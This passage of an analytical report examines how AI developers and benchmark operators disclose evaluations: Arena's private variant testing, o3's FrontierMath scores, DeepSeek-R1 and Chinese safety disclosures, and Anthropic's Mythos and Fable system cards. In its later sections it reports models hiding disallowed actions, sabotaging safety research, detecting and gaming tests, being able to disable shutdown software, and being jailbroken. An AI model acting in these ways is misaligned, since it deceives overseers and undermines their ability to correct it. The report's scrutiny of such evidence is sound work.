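Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it, subject to capacity. It had helped Cohere itself test nine models since January. Arena also said that it published scores only for models that developers released. The reply disappointed Willison because it did not address the problem of developers choosing their best result and hiding the rest. The claim about released models was also odd, because a few weeks earlier, at the Llama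 4 launch, the leaderboard had shown a score for a model that Meta never released.

### What the best of 27 is worth

Part of the advantage is pure luck, and we can estimate how much. Suppose a company submits *N* variants that are all equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the company publishes only the highest, that rating will exceed the true one on average by

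σ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 27 draws this is about 2.0. An error of 10 points would therefore give a spurious gain of about 20 points, although none of the variants is any better than the others.

The error in a model's rating depends on the number of votes. By the standard error formula given earlier, a model that wins half of *n* contests has an error of 0.5/√*n* in its win rate. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the error in the rating is about 347/√*n*. This is only a rough guide because it ignores ties and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

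| Variants tested | *m*(*N*) | Gain from luck, 1,200 votes each | Gain from luck, 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The estimates in the paper are much larger and inconsistent with each other. Singh and colleagues report that a simulation with 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a spread of about 65 points between their scores, far more than voting luck would produce with a thousand votes or more, so the simulated variants must also have differed in quality. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen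 this spread arbitrarily, which seems fair.

The researchers also ran a real experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. This is true, and a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual with errors of that size. But the objection still holds, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from chance.

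They then submitted two versions of a larger model that really were different, and these scored 1097 and 1059. At least some of that gap was probably real. Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good. I think that's right as long as the developer then releases that version, because real improvements last and the effect of luck on the score fades as new votes come in. Meta did not release its experimental version, so people who downloaded Maverick did not benefit from even the real part of that version's advantage.

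Maverick fell thirty places mainly because Arena had originally tested a different model from the one released. Luck can't explain a fall that large. In Cohere's experiments, a 17-point range contained four other models and a 38-point range contained nine, so a lucky gain of 20 points might move a model up about five places, though the gaps between models may be larger or smaller higher up the table.

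### The rest of the audit

Developers whose models appear more often on Arena see more of the users' prompts, and they can train on them. In the same audit, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. The copy trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, while the copy trained with 70% won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result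 may not carry over to live voting. This objection is reasonable, although the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings.

One of Arena's other corrections is weaker than it looks. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true share was 40.9%. The paper gives a similar figure, 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

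Under a policy change in May 2025, LMArena marked a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. If luck inflated a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, and Arena counts old and new votes equally, 60% of the spurious gain would still remain after 2,000 more. In September 2025, Arena extended the warning, by then called "preliminary", to any model that had been tested anonymously, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

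### Two scores for o3

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. Before o3, the best model had solved about 2% of them, so OpenAI's 25.2% for o3 was startling. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of the main set, which makes o3's score modest by later standards.

Epoch AI published its own result for o3 on April 18, 2025, two days after the model's release (Crouse, 2025). The score of about 10% led to accusations that OpenAI had exaggerated. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said the previous December that o3 reached 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI's published results had also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore disclosed that the high score depended on extra computation, although most people remembered only the 25%.

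Chance does not explain the gap. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch 290, so the standard errors are about 3.2 points for the 25.2% and 1.8 points for the 10%. The standard error of the difference is

√(3.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.7 points

The 15.2-point gap is about four times as large. If the two scores measured the same ability on similar problems, a gap this big would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

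Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or more test-time compute, or the difference in problem sets may have affected the scores. The difference in problem sets is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. OpenAI's score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45, while Epoch's 10% on 290 problems means it solved about 29. If Epoch's set included all 180 of OpenAI's problems, o3's score on those 180 in Epoch's test would have been at most 16%.

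The model had changed too. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that every released compute setting was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Because the December version never went on sale, outsiders can't measure how much of the gap came from the model rather than the computation.

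OpenAI had good reasons to make these changes, since most customers would rather have a fast, affordable model than one that is very expensive to run on each problem. But the company used the same name for both versions, which caused confusion. It could have avoided most of this by publishing a new FrontierMath score for the version it was selling, next to the old one.

### Who owned the problems

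OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, and the public learned about its involvement in stages. It commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, owned them, and had access to them and most of the solutions.

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI's funding because their contract required the company's permission, which Epoch did not yet have. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced o3, and the funding became public on the same day as o3's record score on the benchmark, as The Decoder reported. Epoch explained who owned the problems and who had access to them only later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. That was Epoch's own failure, since the contract did not prevent it from telling them that an AI company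 was the sponsor.

The timing mattered because a reader in December could not properly take the conflict of interest into account. A company with the solutions could train on them, or use them to pick the version of its model that scored best. There is no direct evidence here that OpenAI did either. Epoch's 10% is some evidence against simple memorisation, at least for the released model, because a model that had memorised the answers should have scored much higher.

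Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection has some merit because, although withholding the solutions makes cheating harder, a company that knows the questions can still hire mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones.

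By 2026, Epoch AI was reporting the results in a way that lets readers check for such an advantage. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* disclosed that Epoch had tested the model before release and that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set and the solutions to 237. It also gave separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for the rest.

| Problem set | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
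| --- | --- | --- |
| Main set (Tiers 1–3) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Hardest set (Tier 4) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the reverse was true in the hardest set. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant. The ten-point difference in the main set has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage. For the hardest set, Epoch withheld the questions as well as the solutions, as Romer had asked, but 20 problems can reveal only a very large effect.

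### What operators and developers disclose now

Arena's current rules directly address what Meta did. A developer that wants a launch-day score for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model. These conditions appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, and in a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The developer must also make the model available within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days.

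Arena has not adopted the audit's two main proposals, so developers can still test several variants privately, within the system's capacity, and the scores of unreleased variants stay private. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that a score may change, but not whether the developer chose it from two variants or 27.

Settings are easier to see than they were in 2025. Many entries on the leaderboard now include the model's reasoning effort, as in "gpt-6-astra-max", and some on the coding leaderboard also include the harness. Arena also sometimes changes which votes count toward a score. In July 2026, it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's ratings using only votes from July 1 onwards, but gave no reason in its changelog.

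Epoch AI publishes the full prompt, the token limit and a list of changes for FrontierMath, which readers need when comparing older scores with newer ones. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models kept reaching it, and it retested only a selection of recent models. Its first score for o3 therefore comes from a test with a lower token limit than later models had. Epoch also disclosed that xAI had paid for its evaluation of Grok 4, and said it would have published the result whatever it was.

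Developers themselves are less consistent. OpenAI mixed scores from two harnesses in its ARC-AGI-3 comparison for GPT-6 Astra, though it disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote. SpaceXAI stated in its Grok 4.5 card that it had tested the deployed version unless it noted otherwise. Meta gave no such assurance for Maverick. For open-weight models, *The Llama 4 Herd* recommends that anyone reporting a result name the exact files tested and, ideally, their revision. Outsiders can then download the same files and check the result.

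An operator also has to disclose problems with the test itself. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both of o3's scores come from the uncorrected problems, so neither can be compared directly with a score on the new version.

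## DeepSeek-R1 and Chinese developers: detailed methods, few published safety tests

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. Anyone could download the model that DeepSeek had tested, unlike Meta's top-ranked version of Maverick or OpenAI's record-setting o3. But the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has no safety scores. Many later Chinese releases have also come with plenty of detail about methods and very little about safety.

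### What others could reproduce

DeepSeek started from V3, a base model it had released a month earlier. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, mainly for being correct. The training program then calculates

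*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive *Aᵢ* become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Older methods usually train a second network to estimate how good an answer will be, and GRPO saves memory by doing without it.

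DeepSeek first used this method without giving the model any worked solutions to imitate. The resulting model was R1-Zero, whose single-attempt score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek added example solutions and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 7 points. The scores therefore support a claim that R1 was roughly level with o1, but not that it was ahead.

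A team at Berkeley soon used an approach similar to DeepSeek's to teach a small model a number game, reportedly for less than $30. Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and reached 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. In *DAPO* (2025), they suggested that DeepSeek had left out important training details. They reached 50% with their own changes and released their code and data, which DeepSeek had not done for R1.

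DeepSeek wrote in January that it had rewarded harmless answers in the last stage of training. It said this made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, which lowered its score. DeepSeek did not report in the paper how often the model refused dangerous requests.

### What peer review added

Nature published a revised version of the paper on September 17, 2025, after eight referees reviewed it. According to Elizabeth Gibney's news report for the journal, DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down language that made the model sound human and adding details about its training data and safety.

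The revised paper puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of computation on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the base model, which DeepSeek had said cost about $5.6 million to train. Readers could easily mistake the $294,000 for the cost of building R1 from scratch.

DeepSeek also explained how it had looked for contamination. It searched its training data for word sequences that matched test questions and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this method misses paraphrased questions, so older benchmarks might still be contaminated. Outsiders can't repeat the search because DeepSeek has not released the data.

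The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI models' outputs. DeepSeek said that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Gibney that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked well enough without such copying. The detailed description of the method therefore helped outsiders assess DeepSeek's answer, even though they could not inspect its training data.

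DeepSeek's new safety tests covered harmful requests, several languages and jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without its "risk control system", a separate filter on its service, as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o. It said the filter raised R1's safety to a superior level. People who run the downloaded weights do not get that filter unless they add one. DeepSeek also warned that further training could weaken R1's protections. These results are candid and useful, but DeepSeek published them 240 days after releasing R1, when it had already replaced R1 with newer models in its own chatbot.

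### Nine results at launch in 857 releases

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety test disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to September 15, 2026, and could match a safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch.

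According to Antipov's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted only published results for a specific model version on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company tests its models would not count. The rule is sensible because a buyer needs results for the model on sale, but it also excludes results for closely related models, such as those Google has relied on for its Flash models.

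Another 16 releases got results after launch. The median delay was 42 days, the same as Grok 4's, and the longest was 349 days. These 16 and the nine make 25 releases, and the published summaries don't explain the timing of the other six.

The 857 releases average one every two and a half days, so they must include many minor versions, which lowers the share with published safety results. A company that publishes thorough tests for its flagship and none for nine smaller versions has a share of 10%, even though most of its customers may use the flagship. But even if only 100 of the releases were major and all 31 results belonged to those, just 31% of major releases would have published safety results, and 9% would have had them at launch.

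The long period also explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Few developers anywhere published such tests in 2021, but SemiAnalysis also found no results for 93% of reasoning model releases, nearly all of which date from late 2024 or later. The nine documents that did appear on time were also narrow. Antipov reports that four covered behavioural safety and only three covered cyberattack or biological capabilities, and that the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of those capabilities.

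No equivalent count seems to exist for American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses companies as a whole, praising OpenAI's outside testing, for example, and doesn't give the share of releases with published safety results. Comparing the 3.6% with American flagship models alone would be unfair, because an American count would also include minor versions and releases such as GPT-4.1, which had no safety results at launch. I still expect the American share to be much higher, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish at least some safety results with their largest models.

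### Tests that stay private

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but the companies may have tested some of those models privately. Chinese institutions do hold test results that they have not published for each model. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk but has anonymised most of its reported results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. So a DeepSeek user can't tell which rating applies to which model.

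The evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations is weaker. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs them before each release without telling the public. The post's author thinks there is less than a one in five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art evaluations of this kind, and objects to the secrecy either way. This estimate is one person's guess, and it doesn't rule out simpler tests.

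Chinese law gives companies another reason to test privately. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering them to the public in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes lists of approved services but not their test results. Review typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and consultants sell help with the paperwork. One consultant promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the regulator rejected them.

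A technical standard sets out what to test, and its 2024 version included numerical pass marks. At least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable, and a model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the later national standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

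But these tests mostly concern content, such as political violations, discrimination and privacy. Antipov reports that China doesn't yet require developers of its most capable models to test for dangerous capabilities. A government framework from September 2026 mentions risks such as models deceiving their evaluators or escaping from test environments, but sets no binding thresholds. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have also started to build a state safety benchmark. If they publish its scores by model, those scores could fill part of the gap that SemiAnalysis found.

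### Open weights as evidence

Defenders of open weights can argue that a missing safety report matters less when anyone can test the model. Outsiders can run the exact released version for as long as they like, without the developer's permission. They can remove its safeguards to see what it can do, and the developer can't quietly change their copy.

Independent behavioural tests can be quick and cheap. Eleven days after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that their jailbreaks had worked on all 50 harmful prompts they tried, for less than $50 in total. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, later tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards against requests related to weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill bypassed the safeguards 98–100% of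 the time in every area.

FAR.AI's result shows that the safeguards were weak, but not how much the answers would help someone build a weapon. Measuring that requires specialists and a dangerous-capability evaluation. The amount of help matters more for open-weight models, because a determined user can train them to stop refusing.

Published weights can also reveal facts that developers would rather not disclose. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in November 2026, Unemployment Labs recovered traces of models' initial values from their published weights and searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts from export to China. The match identifies the hardware that created the initial weights,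 which suggests but does not prove that the companies also trained on Blackwell.

Still, weights are only a partial substitute for documentation. They don't include the training data needed for a proper contamination check, the developer's own test results or its reasons for releasing the model. Large models are also expensive to run. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs at least nine 80-gigabyte chips just to hold them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the largest open-weight model up to then, according to CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion from a Tsinghua University centre. Many academic groups can't run a model this large unless they rent hardware or pay a hosting service.

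Outside results can also be slow. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of R1's May 2025 update about four months after the update's release. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes results harder to interpret. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

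The most serious problem is that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. When outsiders find a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. DeepSeek can fix this in its next model, but not in copies that others have already downloaded. Although open weights make a model easier to check after release, they also make testing before release more important.

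### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmarks, Willison noted. Moonshot offered the model through its API on October 23, 2026, and released the weights on November 4, the deadline it had promised at launch. Outsiders therefore had 12 days to test the model while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Other developers could usefully copy this arrangement, although 12 days is short for a difficult biology or cybersecurity evaluation.

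Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights, so outsiders can't examine them. Customers who want evidence about the model's safety have to rely on what Alibaba publishes and on tests through its service.

| Model | First public access | First card or report | Weights released | Outside testing |
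| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | Same day, without safety scores | Same day | Safety tests after release |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | By May 11, 2026 | Not established | Yes, date not established | Safeguards, by FAR.AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | Not established | November 4, 2026 | Capability, by Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen4-Max | Mid-November 2026 | Not established | Not at launch | Not established |

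### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu and Google signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but DeepSeek did not. In December 2024, DeepSeek joined 16 other Chinese companies in a domestic pledge that covered safety testing and transparency. On December 3, 2026, it published a summary of its own policy for managing the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

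刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the rules for releasing weights. DeepSeek will test every such model as downloaders will run it, without the filters that protect its online service. It then sorts the model into one of three levels for each risk:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
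| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above frontier models available only through controlled services | As for L2, plus an internally recorded safety margin |

The comparison with existing open-weight models makes some sense, since a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already download. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1. But the baseline rises with every stronger release, including DeepSeek's own. A model that needs committee approval today could qualify for L1 a year later, despite being just as dangerous. A series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last, could together add a lot of risk.

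The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy and technical teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. For an L3 model, DeepSeek would record the safety margin internally. Unless it also publishes that record, outsiders will know that the company considered the model safe enough to release, but not on what evidence.

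## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: what a very long system card does and does not establish

DeepSeek plans to record the safety margins of its strongest models internally, whereas Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages of test results with its own. Two of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 help show how much evidence such long documents provide. Anthropic published both on launch day, so critics objected to what it emphasised, what outsiders couldn't verify and what it kept private, rather than to a missing card.

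| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | April 7, 2026, for selected partners | June 9, 2026, Fable for the public and Mythos for selected partners |
| First card | Same day | Same day |
| Version tested | Final version unless stated otherwise | Final version unless stated otherwise |
| Outside testing before release | Government bodies and private groups | METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and others |

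### A card for a model few could use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not releasing generally. Anthropic held the model back mainly because the model could autonomously find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

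The card covers weapons, automated research, cyberattacks, model welfare and benchmark scores. Its longest section, about 90 pages, is on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic reports that its models on rare occasions took clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. A separate document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), sets out the argument about how dangerous this behaviour is, including how the company monitored training and how well the model can keep secrets. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

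Most readers could not rerun any of the tests and could check only whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it chose to publish. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Mythos Preview led the best competitor listed in 17 of 18 published comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points, but warned that every figure came from Anthropic. The partners could try the model on their own code, and the card includes findings from outside testers.

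Anthropic's corrections that week show how little a reader can catch this way. On April 8, it removed a quotation from the card because the words came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days later, it clarified in the risk document that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. The second correction matters more because it narrows a safety claim, and no outside reader could have known that the original claim was too broad.

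Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that the tests could no longer show its limits. The company therefore relied more on trends, which are noisy, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Publishing more benchmark results would not have helped much with this problem.

### Fable 5 and a threshold that moved

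Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect requests in risky areas such as biology and route them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

In a test reported in the biology section, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in language models and asked each pair to design a way of protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs with one on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Six pairs are too few to measure how much of the specialists' advantage remained, and the time saved is only an estimate because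 no pair worked without the model. Anthropic published the result even though it made the company's own conclusion harder to defend.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The conclusion also depends on the definition of the threshold, which had changed since April. In the April card, for Mythos Preview, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged then that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such help, and said it would probably revise the text. In the June card, a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for the scarce specialists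 whose knowledge is the main barrier.

Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds a lot like significant help. The model could therefore arguably have crossed the April threshold while staying below the June one. The new definition is clearer, and the change did not let Anthropic avoid precautions, because it added biology safeguards to Fable 5 anyway. But someone who read only the verdicts would not know that the two cards apply different tests. The length is useful here because it lets readers compare both definitions.

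### Bad results beneath a reassuring summary

The Norwegian research organisation Simula compared the Fable card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal harnesses, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't buy. Simula adds that this is common across the industry.

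Its sharper criticism is about safety areas in which the new model did worse than older ones. According to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula says the model also did worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers thought Anthropic had disclosed these results inconspicuously under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

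The executive summary only partly bears this out. It openly mentions regressions on suicide and self-harm and states that a system prompt change largely dealt with them. On prompt injection, it places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in coding and computer use tests. Mythos 5 therefore did worse than one of them, though few readers would work this out. Anthropic also reports a record low on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

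Simula's case is strongest on safety research. The summary describes Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in alignment and does not mention the sevenfold increase. The section on the institute's alignment tests begins on page 129. Anthropic's launch post likewise described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, based on the company's own automated assessment. But Simula's article does not give the underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less worrying than one from 10% to 70%.

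Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. The tables of contents are consistent with this. The April card has a section of about four pages on contamination, covering three groups of benchmarks. The June card has no such section, although it may discuss contamination under individual benchmarks, and it still includes the blocklist Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam. Simula still rates Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google on contamination.

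### A safeguard that users could not see

The original June card also described a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, for example by building training systems or designing chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might not have safeguards like its own. Fable 5 would be less effective on such requests, and unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, this one would "not be visible to the user". The card therefore disclosed the safeguard, but a user who triggered it would get a worse answer without knowing why. A reader quoted the passage describing the safeguard in a Hacker News thread, *System Card*, before Anthropic replaced it.

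A hidden safeguard of this kind can spoil an outside benchmark test. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of tasks, but only 50% when the safeguard weakens it. If the safeguard affects a tenth of the tasks, the expected score is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

On a benchmark of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the tester would probably attribute the shortfall to chance or the harness. On a benchmark of only AI research tasks, the loss could be the full 30 points. The tester would then conclude that the model was poor at AI research, which is one of the capabilities that safety frameworks are supposed to track. Anthropic's own scores would not drop if it tested Mythos 5 without the safeguard, and nobody outside the company could tell why the two results differed.

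A visible safeguard causes far less trouble because the tester can count the blocked tasks and report them separately. When Anthropic's models refused every CyberGym task, SpaceXAI knew the zeros it recorded were due to refusals.

Anthropic withdrew the hidden version of the safeguard on June 11, two days after the launch. In the apps, requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an Opus model, and the apps notify users when this happens. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they choose the Opus fallback. The change log records the switch, but the model welfare section still describes the earlier version.

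Simula's article appeared after this change but does not mention it. The article describes the models as shut down, so it dates from June 12 or later. Anthropic suspended access that day after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. The criticism is therefore fair to the June 9 card but out of date for the revised one. Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Simula directly, and its June change log mentions no new information on contamination.

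### What a reviewer with private access adds

The nonprofit evaluator METR has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has. Anthropic writes in the Fable card that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was not close to automating AI research. Such agreement may not be fully independent. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reported relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

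METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which cover the company's models and safeguards as a whole. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR mainly disagreed about the alignment tests, which could be misleading if the model detected that it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published an updated review alongside the original because Anthropic was planning to change the report.

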